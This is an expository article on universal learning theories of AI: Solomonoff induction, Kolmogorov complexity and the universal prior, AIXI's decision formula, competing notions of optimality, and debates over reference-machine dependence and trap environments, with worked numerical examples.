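# Universal learning theories of artificial intelligence and their assumptions about physics

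## What a universal learner is, and the terms needed to discuss one

Universal learning theories are mathematical accounts of an agent that could learn to predict, and to act well, in any world whose behaviour a computer program can describe. A universal learner is a predictor or agent that has been proved optimal, in some stated sense, over all such worlds rather than over one kind of task. The theories belong to theoretical computer science and statistics, and researchers have developed them mostly to understand learning rather than to build a product. They want to work out what the best possible learner would do if it knew nothing about its world beforehand. The designer of a chess program can write the rules of chess into it, but a universal learner starts without rules, a list of the objects it will meet, or any hint about which of its inputs matter.

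Theorists of universal learning usually assume unlimited computing power. Much of artificial intelligence then becomes trivial, since a machine could solve chess or Go by working through every possible game. Learning is still not trivial. Leike (2016) points out in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* that an agent in an unknown world has to find out how that world works and decide how much reward to give up in the process.

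The subject is nearly as old as AI research. Ray Solomonoff, who took part in the 1956 Dartmouth workshop where the field began, circulated a report in 1960 and published a full theory of prediction in 1964. His method, Solomonoff induction, considers every program that could have produced the data and gives more weight to shorter ones. Andrey Kolmogorov, who was studying randomness, published the same measure of complexity, based on program length, in 1965. In 1973 Leonid Levin described a search procedure that runs all candidate programs in parallel and gives shorter ones more of the running time. Marcus Hutter combined Solomonoff's predictor with a planner in a 2000 technical report and called the resulting agent AIXI. In 2003 Jürgen Schmidhuber introduced the Gödel machine, a program designed to rewrite itself once it has proved that the rewrite raises its expected utility. In *One Decade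 of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Hutter (2012) attributes the long neglect of Solomonoff's approach to the field's early preference for symbolic logic, though he admits that this is a caricature of the history.

### Machines, programs and complexity

A Turing machine is an idealised computer. It has a tape of squares, a head that reads one square at a time, and a finite table of rules that fixes what the head writes, which way it moves and when it halts. A machine that adds 1 to a binary number needs few rules. The head starts on the rightmost digit. If it reads a 1, it writes 0 and moves left, and if it reads a 0 or a blank square, it writes 1 and halts. Given 1011 (eleven), it changes the last two digits to 0s and the 0 before them to a 1, leaving 1100 (twelve) on the tape.

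A universal Turing machine has a table of rules that lets it carry out the table of any other Turing machine, much as one laptop runs any software. The other machine's rules are written on its tape in an agreed code. If the tape holds the adder's rules followed by 1011, the universal machine produces 1100, as the adder does. The coded rules are a program, and since a program is a string of 0s and 1s, it has a length in bits.

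The length of the shortest program that prints a string measures how simple the string is. A string of a million digits in which 0 and 1 alternate can be printed by the instruction "print 01 500000 times", which has 21 characters, or 168 bits at eight bits a character. A record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has no program much shorter than itself, because there are far fewer short programs than long strings. Fewer than one string in a million has a program more than 20 bits shorter than the string itself.

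The Kolmogorov complexity of a string is the length of the shortest program that prints it. That length depends on the programming language, so the theorist has to pick one universal machine, the reference machine, and count bits on it. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, recall the classical result that changing the machine shifts every string's complexity by at most a constant, roughly the length of a translator from one language to the other. If the translator takes 2,000 bits, the shift is negligible for a library of several billion bits, but for the alternating string above it could be twelve times the original complexity.

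A quantity is computable if some program can calculate it to any desired precision and then halt, as programs can for pi. Kolmogorov complexity is not computable, but it is limit-computable, which means that a program can produce a series of answers that eventually settles on the true value. One such program runs all programs side by side, starting new ones as time goes on, and records the length of the shortest one so far that has printed the string and halted. The recorded length can only fall, so it eventually reaches the true value and stays there. Nobody can tell when this has happened, because a shorter program may still be running, and Turing proved that no general method can decide whether a running program will ever halt.

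Leike compares such a procedure to an "anytime" algorithm, which a user can interrupt at any moment for a provisional answer. He holds that any ideal of a perfect agent must be at least limit-computable, since an ordinary machine cannot even approach what lies beyond that level. Hutter described AIXI's actions as limit-computable in his survey, but Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of AIXI*, proved that by default they are not. They also proved that the actions become limit-computable if the agent's expected reward is allowed to fall short of the best by some small chosen margin.

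### Priors and Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule is the arithmetic of changing one's mind on evidence. Each hypothesis starts with a probability, its prior. When data arrive, one multiplies each prior by the probability that the hypothesis gave to those data, and then rescales the results so that they add up to one. In symbols, for a hypothesis *h* and data *d*,

P(*h* | *d*) = P(*h*) · P(*d* | *h*) / Σ P(*h*′) · P(*d* | *h*′),

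where the sum runs over all the hypotheses *h*′ under consideration.

Suppose a box holds nine fair coins and one coin with heads on both sides. Someone draws a coin at random and tosses five heads in a row. The two-headed coin had a prior probability of 0.1 and was certain to give five heads. The fair coins had a combined prior of 0.9 and a 1 in 32 chance of doing so. Multiplying each prior by the chance of five heads gives 0.1 and about 0.028, so the probability that the coin is two-headed has risen to 0.78. To predict the next toss, a Bayesian averages the predictions of both hypotheses, weighted by their probabilities, instead of using only the likelier one. The probability of heads is therefore 0.78 × 1 + 0.22 × ½, or 0.89.

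The prior can outweigh the evidence for a long time. If only one coin in a million were two-headed, the same five heads would leave the probability of having drawn it at about three in a hundred thousand, and it would take twenty heads to raise that to about one half. A hypothesis with a prior probability of zero stays at zero whatever the evidence. A learner meant for every computable world therefore needs a prior that rules none of them out, and the universal prior does this by giving each program a weight of 2 to the power of minus its length in bits.

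### Action, observation and reward

An agent's actions affect what it will see next, whereas a weather forecaster's predictions don't change the weather. The usual model of an agent comes from reinforcement learning, the study of learning by trial and error. At each time step the agent takes an action, and the environment returns an observation and a number called the reward. The environment is everything that responds to the agent's actions, treated as one unknown program or probability law. The history is the record of all actions, observations and rewards so far, and a policy is a rule that picks the next action for any history.

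Leike gives the example of a robot that acts by moving its motors and sending data over a network, observes through cameras and other sensors, and receives rewards from a human supervisor or from a module that checks whether it has reached a goal. Rewards may be very sparse. Hutter mentions a chess player that receives +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 at every other moment, and so has to work out which of its moves contributed to the result.

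The agent tries to maximize its expected total reward. In an endless run that total can be infinite, so theorists commonly discount later rewards. If each step's reward counts for 99 per cent as much as the one before, all the steps after the first 459 carry less than one per cent of the total weight. The discount therefore determines how far ahead the agent should plan and how long an experiment remains worthwhile.

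Most research on reinforcement learning adds assumptions that make the loop manageable, and a universal theory has to do without several of them. Leike drops, among others, the assumptions that the latest observation contains everything relevant, that the environment has finitely many states, and that the agent can recover from any mistake. The last is harmless in a video game, where the agent can start again after losing, but a robot that drives off a cliff gets no second attempt, so it cannot learn to avoid cliffs by trial and error.

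### Three meanings of "optimal"

No agent can be the best in every world, because while it is learning which world it is in, it does worse than a policy tailored to that world. Hutter (2002) acknowledges this about his own agent in *Self-Optimizing and Pareto-Optimal Policies in General Environments based on Bayes-Mixtures*, adding that the tailored policy would probably do worse in other worlds. Claims of optimality therefore use weaker definitions of the word.

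An agent has ten turns to pull either a red lever or a blue one. In one possible world, red always gives a reward of 1 and blue gives nothing. In a second world, the rewards are reversed. The agent's prior assigns probability 0.9 to the first world and 0.1 to the second. The table shows the total reward three policies earn in each of these worlds and in a trick world introduced later.

| Policy | Red pays | Blue pays | Average under the prior | Trick world |
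|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red first; if it pays nothing, blue from then on | 10 | 9 | 9.9 | 0 |
| Blue first; if it pays nothing, red from then on | 9 | 10 | 9.1 | 9 |
| Red always | 10 | 0 | 9.0 | 9 |

A policy is best on average, or Bayes-optimal, if no other policy has a higher expected reward under the prior. In this example, the Bayes-optimal policy is to try red first. If the two prior probabilities were swapped, trying blue first would be better by the same margin, although the levers themselves would be unchanged. The Legg–Hutter score, which Shane Legg and Hutter proposed in 2007 as a measure of intelligence, averages a policy's expected reward over all computable environments, with simpler ones weighted more, so it also depends on a prior.

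A policy is Pareto-optimal if no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. If we consider only the first two worlds, "red always" is not Pareto-optimal, because trying red first earns as much where red is rewarded and nine more where blue is rewarded. Both policies that switch are Pareto-optimal. Hutter proved in 2002 that his kind of Bayesian agent is always Pareto-optimal, and called Pareto optimality a necessary condition for an agent aiming to be optimal.

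Pareto optimality turned out to be a very weak condition. Leike and Hutter, in their paper on bad priors, proved that every policy, even one of doing nothing, is Pareto-optimal once the class of environments includes all the computable ones. The trick world shows why. Its first turn gives no reward, whichever lever the agent pulls. If the agent pulls red on the second turn, that turn and every later one give a reward of 1. If it pulls blue, it never gets any reward. In this world "red always" earns nine and the policy that tries red first earns nothing, so that policy no longer does at least as well as "red always" in every world. The general proof works the same way. For any policy and any rival that might dominate it, there is a computable world that runs identically for both until their actions first differ, then gives full reward forever for the first policy's action and nothing for any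 other.

An agent is asymptotically optimal if its expected future reward converges over time to the best that any policy could obtain from the same point onwards. If the levers run for ever, both switching policies reach this optimum by the second turn in the first two worlds, while "red always" never reaches it in the world where blue gives the reward. A policy that wasted a million turns before it started to learn would also qualify, because the definition sets no deadline. The advantage of this criterion is that it does not depend on a prior, and Leike concludes that it is the only one he examined that is demanding, achievable and objective. Stronger guarantees, such as a limit on how fast the total reward lost through learning can grow, are impossible in such a general setting, because one irreversible mistake can deprive the agent of all later reward.

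An agent can count as asymptotically optimal even after it has lost all chance of reward, as the trick world shows. The agent that tries red first switches to blue on the second turn and gets nothing from then on, but it counts as optimal because no policy could get anything from that point either. Leike notes more generally that once an agent has fallen into a trap, all its actions are equally good. Worse, to be asymptotically optimal in every computable world, an agent has to try the traps, because any of them might conceal a large reward. Laurent Orseau showed that an agent can be Bayes-optimal over all computable worlds and still fail to be asymptotically optimal.

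### The assumptions behind the proofs

The theorems about Solomonoff induction and AIXI also need assumptions about the world and the learner's place in it. The world must follow a computable law. For our universe, that is a claim about physics, close to the physical Church–Turing thesis, which holds that a Turing machine can simulate every physically possible process. The learner must be able to consult every program without using time, memory or energy. The agent must also be outside the world, affecting it only through its chosen actions and receiving only observations and rewards from it, and must be unable to alter the source of the reward signal.

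## Solomonoff induction: prediction from every computable hypothesis

Solomonoff induction treats learning as predicting a string of 0s and 1s, one bit at a time. The learner sees the bits so far, gives a probability for the next one, and then finds out what it was. Weather records, share prices and number puzzles all fit this format once encoded as bits.

### The universal prior

Suppose the reference machine reads its program from one tape, bit by bit, and prints on another tape, where it cannot erase anything. Someone fills the program tape by tossing a coin for each bit. The universal prior of a string *x*, written M(*x*), is the probability that the machine's output begins with *x*. Any particular program *p* of length ℓ(*p*) turns up with probability 2 to the minus ℓ(*p*), so

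M(*x*) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(*p*)),

where the sum runs over the programs whose output begins with *x*. Only minimal programs count, meaning those that would no longer print *x* if they lost bits from the end. Without this restriction, the sum would count the same program again for every string of useless bits added to it.

Hutter (2007), in *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation*, reaches the same formula without coin flips. He gives equal weight to all programs of some fixed, large length and takes the fraction that print *x*. This favours short programs. A 10-bit program that prints *x* has 1,024 extensions to 20 bits, all of which also print *x*, so it counts 1,024 times as much as a single 20-bit program.

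The learner assigns probability M(*x*1)/M(*x*) to the next bit being 1, where *x*1 is *x* followed by a 1. This is Bayes' rule with programs as the hypotheses. The learner discards any program that has printed a wrong bit, and the remaining programs keep their relative weights.

Imagine a machine with only three programs, and suppose that the data so far are 010.

| Output of the program | Length | Prior weight | Probability after 010 |
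|---|---|---|---|
| 00000000… | 2 bits | 1/4 | 0 |
| 01010101… | 3 bits | 1/8 | 0.8 |
| 01000100… | 5 bits | 1/32 | 0.2 |

The second bit rules out the program that prints only zeros. The weights of the other two programs add up to 5/32, and dividing each by that total gives 0.8 and 0.2. The 3-bit program prints a 1 next and the 5-bit program prints a 0, so the learner predicts a 1 with probability 0.8. On a real universal machine, infinitely many programs are consistent with any finite record.

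Each program is deterministic, but M also covers laws that involve chance, because a program can keep reading coin tosses from the tape and use them as its source of randomness. Hutter shows that M agrees, up to a constant factor, with a weighted average of all computable probability laws (and some slightly less tractable ones), where each law's weight is 2 to the minus its complexity. Some programs print *x* and then nothing more, so M(*x*0) and M(*x*1) add up to less than M(*x*). The usual remedy is to rescale the two so that the predictions add up to one.

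### Dominance and the error bound

Let μ be the law that really generates the data, and K(μ) its Kolmogorov complexity in bits. The theory rests on a property called dominance:

M(*x*) ≥ *c* · 2^(−K(μ)) · μ(*x*) for every string *x*,

where the constant *c* depends on the reference machine and not on *x*. The coin tosses have a chance of 2^(−K(μ)) of spelling out the shortest program for μ, and if they do, the rest of the tape supplies the randomness with which that program prints each string as often as μ requires. However long the data grow, M never underrates them by more than a fixed factor compared with the true law.

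When the law produces one fixed sequence, M of the first *n* bits is the product of the probabilities that the learner gave to each of those bits in turn. If the law takes 20 bits, dominance keeps this product above roughly one in a million. The product halves each time the learner gives the correct bit only an even chance, so this can happen only about 20 times. *On the Foundations of Universal Sequence Prediction* (Hutter, 2006) uses this to give a short proof that the probabilities given to wrong bits add up to at most K(μ) ln 2 over the infinite sequence.

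For laws that involve chance, the proof compares the learner's probability for a 1 at each step, *z*, with the true probability, *y*. By dominance, the logarithm of μ(*x*)/M(*x*) is at most K(μ) ln 2 plus a constant. The average of this logarithm under the true law is the relative entropy, a standard measure of how far one probability law lies from another. Since the probability of a string is a product over its bits, the relative entropy splits into a sum with one term for each prediction, and each term is at least 2(*y* − *z*)². Halving both sides gives the bound on the total expected squared error:

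Σ E[(*y* − *z*)²] ≤ ½ ln 2 · K(μ), plus a constant.

Half of ln 2 is about 0.347, so for a law of 1,000 bits the squared gaps can total at most about 347. A forecaster who always said "50 per cent" on a sequence of all 1s would exceed that total within 1,400 bits. Hutter (2001), in *New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction*, states the bound with this factor and credits it to a paper that Solomonoff published 14 years after his original theory. Hutter's derivation includes the additive constant, but his main inequality omits it. His 2006 paper gives the bound as K(μ) ln 2, or 693 for the same law, because it adds the squared gaps for both symbols, which are equal in a binary sequence.

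Hutter proved that replacing Solomonoff's prior with any other prior that has a short program can improve the bound by at most a constant. A counting argument also shows that, for most laws, any predictor must make a number of errors proportional to the law's complexity.

### When the errors fall

The bound limits the total error but not when errors occur. With a total of 347, the learner's probability could be off by more than 0.1 on as many as 34,700 predictions on average, and these could come at the start or after a billion successful predictions. Hutter admits that after a fixed number of observations such totals "give no guarantee on the next instance".

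Hutter found only a weak limit for single predictions. After *n* 1s in a row, the learner gives a 0 a probability of about 2^(−K(*n*)), where K(*n*) is the complexity of the number *n*. For most *n* this is below 1/*n*, but it jumps whenever *n* has a short description. If the 1s stand for sunrises, the learner gives the sun failing to rise a higher probability after 2^20 days (nearly 2,900 years) than after some patternless number of days close by. Hutter grants that this looks odd. He defends it with the example of 1 January 2000, when people expected software failures because the number was special, and points out that the jumps have a finite sum.

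A limit on the errors still to come is more useful than a limit on the total. Chernov, Hutter and Schmidhuber (2007), in *Algorithmic Complexity Bounds on Future Prediction Errors*, derived such a limit by replacing the complexity of the law in the original bound with its complexity given the data already seen, plus a term for the length of those data. Hutter gives the example of a source that repeatedly sends the same picture, which takes a million bits to describe. The original bound allows hundreds of thousands of errors. Once the learner has seen the picture, the law can be described as "send it again", and the new bound allows only a few more errors.

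A small total squared error does not by itself guarantee few wrong guesses. Suppose a predictor that knows the true law errs at step *n* with probability 1/*n*², and Solomonoff's predictor errs with probability 1/*n*. The squared gaps between these probabilities have a finite sum, yet Solomonoff's predictor makes infinitely many errors on average, while the informed predictor makes finitely many. A separate theorem in Hutter's 2001 paper rules this out. If E is the number of errors expected of the informed predictor and H is the total relative entropy, Solomonoff's predictor is expected to make fewer than H + √(2EH) additional errors. For a 1,000-bit law, H is at most about 693, so the excess is below about 693 if the informed predictor makes no errors, and below about 38,000, or four per cent, if it makes a million.

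### The case for the universal prior

The argument that a rational learner should predict in this way has five premises:

1. Any question about the future can take the form of a question about the next bit of a string.
2. A computable law, possibly one that involves chance, generates the string.
3. A learner without prior knowledge should give every computable law a positive probability.
4. It should give simpler laws more, and the length of a program on the reference machine measures simplicity.
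5. It should revise these probabilities by Bayes' rule.

Together they lead to M, and the error bound then shows that the learner will succeed whichever computable law is true.

The choice of encoding in premise 1 affects the predictions, since the same share prices can be encoded as many different strings. Neth (2022) mentions this worry in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* but sets it aside because the choice of reference machine raises it more directly.

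Premise 2 is a claim about nature, but Sterkenburg (2026) explains in *Solomonoff induction* that one can avoid it by comparing the learner with its competitors instead of with the truth. The comparison uses logarithmic loss, the negative logarithm of the probability a forecast gave to the bit that occurred. On every sequence, whether or not a computable law produced it, the total loss of a weighted mixture of predictors exceeds that of any one of them by at most a constant, which depends only on that predictor's initial weight. The learner then succeeds wherever some computable method succeeds. Sterkenburg objects that a mixture of all computable predictors is not itself computable, so it is outside the class of methods among which it is supposed to be best.

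Premise 3 solves an old problem about generalisation. Pierre-Simon Laplace's rule treats every proportion of black ravens as equally likely at the start, and after *n* black ravens it gives the next one a probability of (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2) of being black. After a million black ravens, the rule puts the chance that the next billion are all black at one in a thousand. It puts the chance that all ravens for ever are black at zero, however many black ones have been seen. The universal prior gives "always black" a positive weight from the start, and a long run of black ravens pushes its probability towards one.

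Most of the controversy concerns premise 4 and starts from a gap in the argument. The proof of convergence needs positive weights but not larger weights for simpler laws. For any positive prior, the same steps give a finite bound on the total error, equal to half the natural logarithm of one over the true law's weight.

### Dependence on the reference machine

If the machine in the table above had used 3 bits for 01000100… and 5 bits for 01010101…, the learner would have predicted a 0 with probability 0.8 from the same data. The theory provides no basis for calling either assignment more correct.

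The defenders first reply that a translator between machines adds a constant overhead, so changing machines can alter the error bound only by a limited amount. With a translator of 2,000 bits, the bound for a 1,000-bit law could rise from 347 to about 1,040, which hardly matters over a billion predictions.

The choice of universal machine can matter a great deal over a thousand predictions. Any universal machine can be modified to make a second one that behaves as follows. If the program tape starts with 0, the new machine prints ten 0s and then 1s forever. If the tape starts with 10, it prints eleven 0s before the 1s, if it starts with 110, twelve, and so on. Only if the tape starts with a thousand 1s does the new machine run the rest of the tape as the original would. The new machine is still universal, and the overhead is exactly 1,000 bits. Suppose the data are all 0s. After ten of them,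 the program that switches to 1s at that point has at least as much weight as all the other surviving programs together, so the learner gives a 1 at least an even chance. An eleventh 0 rules out that program, but the program that switches one step later then has at least half the remaining weight. The learner makes the same mistake a thousand times in a row, for a total squared error of at least 250, before its predictions match those it would make with the original machine.

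Neth calls machines of this kind "gruesome", after the philosopher Nelson Goodman's invented colour "grue", which applies to emeralds that are green if already observed and blue otherwise. Every green emerald seen so far is also grue, and "all emeralds are green" is not simpler than "all emeralds are grue" in a language that has "grue" as a basic word. Neth concludes that the theory gives no reason to expect green emeralds unless someone first justifies the choice of a natural machine. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) also notes, following Leike and Hutter, that a poor enough choice of machine makes the error bounds arbitrarily large.

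The constant in the overhead argument is constant only once both machines are fixed, so Sterkenburg stresses the order of the choices. If the machines are chosen first, the difference in complexity per bit vanishes as the string grows. But scientists always have a finite record, and when the string is given first, the difference between its complexities on two machines chosen afterwards can be arbitrarily large.

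Hutter concedes that predictions for strings shorter than a typical translator "can be arbitrary". He proposes lengthening the data by giving the learner all existing scientific knowledge first and treating the new observations as its continuation, which is how people predict in practice. This fixes the problem for machines that make peculiar predictions after ten 0s, but not for every peculiar machine, because someone could repeat the construction above with the scientific record in place of the ten 0s. Hutter therefore claims only that the predictions become less sensitive to the choice among "reasonable" machines. He counts an additive constant of 100 as reasonable, and perhaps even one of 2 to the power of 30. A translator that long could add some 370 million to the error bound.

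The overhead argument therefore works for anyone who already accepts that ordinary programming languages are natural. That assumption is modest, but it is still about which patterns to expect. It would be circular to choose the machine because it gives familiar regularities short descriptions and then cite the theory as the reason to expect those regularities.

### What simplicity contributes

Many writers present Solomonoff's theory as a mathematical foundation for Occam's razor, the principle of preferring simple hypotheses. They argue that because the universal prior favours short programs and provably predicts well, favouring simplicity leads to good prediction.

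Sterkenburg finds the link to simplicity weak because the proof relies on dominance. The same class of priors has several mathematical descriptions. One feeds coin tosses to universal machines, which visibly gives short programs more weight. Another feeds the machines a different random source, and the connection between length and weight disappears. A third uses a mixture whose weights follow any computable rule that keeps them positive. All of these produce dominant predictors, so the guarantee applies to all of them, and he finds it unclear what simplicity adds to the explanation. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* strengthens his case by proving that some predictors have the same optimality properties as Solomonoff's but are not Solomonoff priors for any universal machine.

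A defender can answer that some preference for simplicity is unavoidable. The weights of infinitely many hypotheses must add up to no more than one, so at most a thousand of them can have a weight above one in a thousand. Since only finitely many programs are shorter than any given length, the weights must eventually shrink as programs get longer. Hutter also proved that no other prior with a short program improves the bound by more than a constant, which suggests that program length is a good guide to how fast the weights should shrink.

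Both points are correct, but neither fully justifies Occam's razor. The weights must shrink in the long run, but they can still rank the first billion hypotheses in any order, and those are the ones that matter to a scientist comparing two theories. The constant in Hutter's proof includes the complexity of the rival prior, so it also depends on the machine. The two points support only a very mild version of the razor, a rule against giving all one's confidence to complicated hypotheses.

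### Neth's dilemma

Defenders have a second reply to the problem of the reference machine, which Neth calls the convergence reply. Any two universal priors dominate each other, so by a theorem David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved in 1962, their predictions converge with probability one as the data accumulate. Another objection is that M is incomputable, so nobody can use it. Defenders answer that computable methods can approximate M, and that M can serve as what Solomonoff called a "gold standard" for them. One approximation stops searching for programs after a set time. Hutter also lists file compressors and Schmidhuber's Speed Prior, which penalises slow programs.

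Neth argues that nobody can give both replies at once. He relies on a construction that Hilary Putnam published in 1963. For any computable predictor, Putnam's method builds a sequence whose next bit is 1 if the predictor's probability for a 1 is below one half, and 0 otherwise. The sequence is computable because the predictor is, yet the predictor never assigns the correct bit a probability above one half. Its squared error is at least a quarter at every step, so the total error grows without limit, and the predictor assigns the whole sequence a probability of zero. Every computable approximation to M therefore rules out some computable sequence from the start.

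Different approximations can rule out different sequences, and then the convergence theorem no longer applies. For example, one predictor might treat every bit as a fair coin toss, while another gives half its prior to fair coin tosses and half to an endless run of 0s. If the data are all 0s, their disagreement grows with the shared evidence, because the second predictor's probability that the run will never end approaches 1 while the first's stays at 0. Neth cites a general theorem by Michael Nielsen and Rush Stewart that when one prior gives positive probability to something that another rules out, it must also give positive probability to such a growing disagreement.

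Sterkenburg observes that any computable prediction method, even one that treats every bit as a fair coin flip, counts as an approximation to Solomonoff induction for some choice of universal machine and finite search limit. A defender could accept only approximations that agree on what is impossible. But those approximations would all rule out some of the same computable sequences in advance, and Neth objects that this brings back the substantive assumptions about the world that the theory was meant to avoid.

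The best escape from the dilemma that Neth considers is that the learner's real probabilities are those of M, and the approximations are only tools for calculating them, as a pocket calculator is for square roots. He grants that this would work if an agent could have an incomputable prior, but he doubts that it can, since any physical agent seems able to represent and act on only a computable one. Whether he is right depends on what it takes for an agent to have a prior, which he leaves open, so the dilemma does not strictly prove the defender wrong. It does show that the guarantee of eventual agreement holds for M and does not automatically hold for anything that runs on a computer.

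An approximation can also be close to M and still predict badly. *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (2026) proves that a predictor can be arbitrarily close to the universal mixture, on average over the strings the mixture generates, and still have a total squared error that grows exponentially with the complexity of the true law. The proof makes the predictions worse only on a history that is very improbable under the mixture but certain under one particular law. If that law takes 20 bits to describe, its history has a prior probability of roughly one in a million. Replacing 1,000 correct predictions along that history with coin tosses adds about a thousandth of a bit to the average divergence from the mixture. In a world that follows the law, those 1,000 predictions have a total squared error of 500, counted over both symbols, whereas the bound for exact Solomonoff induction is about 14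 plus a constant.

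## AIXI: choosing actions under the universal prior

Hutter's AIXI combines Solomonoff's kind of prediction with a planner, so unlike Solomonoff's learner, it can influence the data it predicts. *Machine Super Intelligence* (Legg, 2008) derives AIXI by starting with an agent that knows the law of its environment. This agent calculates the expected reward of each action by considering every possible future, then takes the action with the highest. For an agent that does not know the law, Hutter replaces the law with the universal prior, as Solomonoff did for prediction. In AIXI, the programs in this prior take the agent's actions as input and produce percepts, each consisting of an observation and a reward.

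### The formula

Suppose the agent lives for *m* steps and has reached step *k*. Hutter defines its next action in one line:

*a*ₖ = arg max Σ … max Σ (*r*ₖ + … + *r*ₘ) · Σ 2^(−ℓ(*q*))

The first maximum runs over the possible actions at step *k*, the sum after it runs over the percepts that might follow, and the pairs continue in this way to step *m*. The last sum runs over every program *q* that prints the percepts of steps 1 to *m* when it receives the actions of steps 1 to *m*. The formula is easiest to read from the inside out:

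1. Weigh the programs. Take one possible future, meaning an action and a percept for every remaining step. Add up the weights of all the programs that would print the percepts received so far and then the imagined ones. Programs that contradict the history contribute nothing, and this elimination is all the learning that AIXI does.
2. Average over percepts. Multiply the total reward in each possible future by the weight of that future, and add up the results for all the percepts that could follow the final action.
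3. Maximise over actions. Keep the final action for which this sum is largest.
4. Repeat to the present. Do the same for the step before, assuming that the agent will choose its final action in the way just worked out, and continue back to step *k*.

The sums and maxima alternate because the agent sees the result of each action before choosing the next. Its plan can therefore branch, so that it pulls the lever again if the first pull brings a reward and leaves it alone otherwise. A chess program searches similarly, but it assumes the opponent's best reply, while AIXI averages over the possible results. The weights do not add up to one, but dividing them all by their total would not change which action is best.

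With two actions and two possible percepts at each step, ten steps have more than a million possible futures, and the agent has to consider infinitely many programs for each. In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, Hutter (2003) calls the model's incomputability its major drawback and describes AIXItl, a version that limits running time and program length.

### A worked decision

The formula has no separate rule for when to experiment. AIXI gathers information only when the expected benefit to its later choices outweighs the reward it gives up. For example, suppose an agent can stay where it is, for a reward of 1 per step, or pull a lever. Its history is consistent with two worlds, A with probability 0.8 and B with probability 0.2. The lever gives no reward in world A and a reward of 3 every time in world B, so one pull reveals which world the agent is in.

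With one step left, pulling the lever has an expected reward of 0.2 × 3 = 0.6, less than the 1 from staying, so the agent stays. With three steps left, it can pull once and then choose whichever action gives more reward. It gets 3 + 3 + 3 = 9 in world B and 0 + 1 + 1 = 2 in world A. The expected total is 0.2 × 9 + 0.8 × 2 = 3.4, which is more than the 3 it would get by staying. The last column of the table shows a variant in which pulling the lever in world A permanently ends all reward.

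| Steps left | Always stay | Pull once, then do what pays better | The same, if the lever is deadly in world A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 2 | 2.0 | 1.2 |
| 3 | 3 | 3.4 | 1.8 |
| 10 | 10 | 13.2 | 6.0 |

With the harmless lever, the first pull lowers the agent's reward by 0.4 on average, and knowing which world it is in raises its reward by 0.4 at every later step. The pull leaves the expected total unchanged with two steps left and increases it with three or more.

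The horizon therefore determines whether the agent experiments. If world B had a probability of only 0.01, the agent would need 50 remaining steps for a pull to be worthwhile. An agent that lives for ever but discounts each step's reward by 5 per cent behaves as if it always had 20 steps left, so it never pulls the lever, although a pull would lose it almost no reward in the long run. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), the paper that introduced their score, Legg and Hutter object to fixed horizons because for any such horizon some task needs a longer one. They consider weighting the reward at step *i* by 1/*i*² instead, which makes the agent look ahead in proportion to its age, so it eventually pulls the harmless lever.

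### Traps and the single life

A longer horizon does not make the agent pull the deadly lever, because pulling it is worth an average of 0.6 per step and staying is worth 1, however many steps remain. The agent never pulls it, so in world B it gives up two thirds of the reward it could have had. Staying gives the same reward in both worlds, so nothing the agent sees can change its probability of 0.8 for world A. It would pull the lever only if it started with a probability above one third for world B.

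The agent's choice to stay is correct by the standard of expected reward, because staying would earn more on average if it faced the same choice in many separate lives. But neither this agent nor any other can be guaranteed to learn the best behaviour in whichever world it inhabits. Pulling the lever loses everything in world A, and never pulling it loses two thirds of the possible reward in world B. Choosing by a coin toss only spreads the risk over the two worlds. Since a short program can describe either world, no agent with a single life can be sure of learning safely in every computable environment.

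Legg and Hutter accept this consequence. They imagine a questioner who lays twenty $10 notes on a table, points to each in turn and asks "Yes or No?" A player who answers "Yes" gets the note. By the thirteenth note, any sensible player has learned to answer "Yes", but this time the questioner shoots anyone who does. A less intelligent player who has not noticed the pattern might say "No" and live. *Universal Intelligence* still treats "Yes" as the intelligent answer, because it was the most likely to succeed given what the player knew. On this view, an agent is intelligent if it judges well under a reasonable prior, even if its judgement can get it killed.

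Hutter writes that a robot controlled by AIXI would start with almost no knowledge of the world and would need a teacher, much as young animals need a safe place to grow up. Without one, it would run out of battery. A teacher reduces the danger from traps. But a safe early environment is an assumption about the world, and the proofs for all computable environments do not include it.

### Environments that allow self-optimising behaviour

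An agent is self-optimising in a class of environments if its average reward per step approaches the best possible average in every environment in the class. This is possible with the harmless lever but not with the deadly one. With the harmless lever, a policy that pulls once and then takes whichever action gives more reward loses at most 1 in total, which becomes negligible over a long life.

Hutter's 2002 paper, *Self-Optimizing and Pareto-Optimal Policies in General Environments based on Bayes-Mixtures*, proved that if any policy is self-optimising in a class, then so is the Bayesian agent whose prior covers exactly that class. The proof compares shortfalls, meaning how much less a policy earns than the best policy for each environment. The Bayesian agent has the highest average reward under its prior, so its average shortfall is no larger than any rival's. Its shortfall in the true environment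 is one term in that average, with a weight *w*, so

shortfall in the true environment ≤ (rival's average shortfall) / *w*.

If the rival's shortfall per step shrinks to zero in every environment, so does the right-hand side. A small weight makes the guarantee slow to take effect. If the true environment has weight 1/1000, the Bayesian agent's shortfall may at first be up to a thousand times the rival's average shortfall.

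Hutter's main example is the class of ergodic Markov decision processes. In a Markov decision process, the next percept depends only on the latest percept and action. The process is ergodic if some policy would keep returning to every state forever, so the agent can always get back from wherever it has gone. One self-optimising policy for this class first acts at random, estimates how each action leads from state to state, and then follows the best policy for those estimates. With a lifetime of a million steps, the agent can act at random for about the first 10,000. The average loss per step is then inversely proportional to the cube root of the lifetime, so a lifetime a thousand times longer cuts the loss to about a tenth.

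Other classes of environment allow self-optimising behaviour for the same reason. A player who chooses among slot machines with fixed odds, or who guesses the next symbol of a sequence, loses only the current step's reward by choosing badly. Legg classified such environments to identify where universal agents can learn to behave optimally. For agents that discount the future, Hutter's result on ergodic processes also requires the horizon to grow without limit. Discounting by a fixed percentage does not meet this condition, as in the case of the agent that gives the harmless lever a 1 per cent chance of paying.

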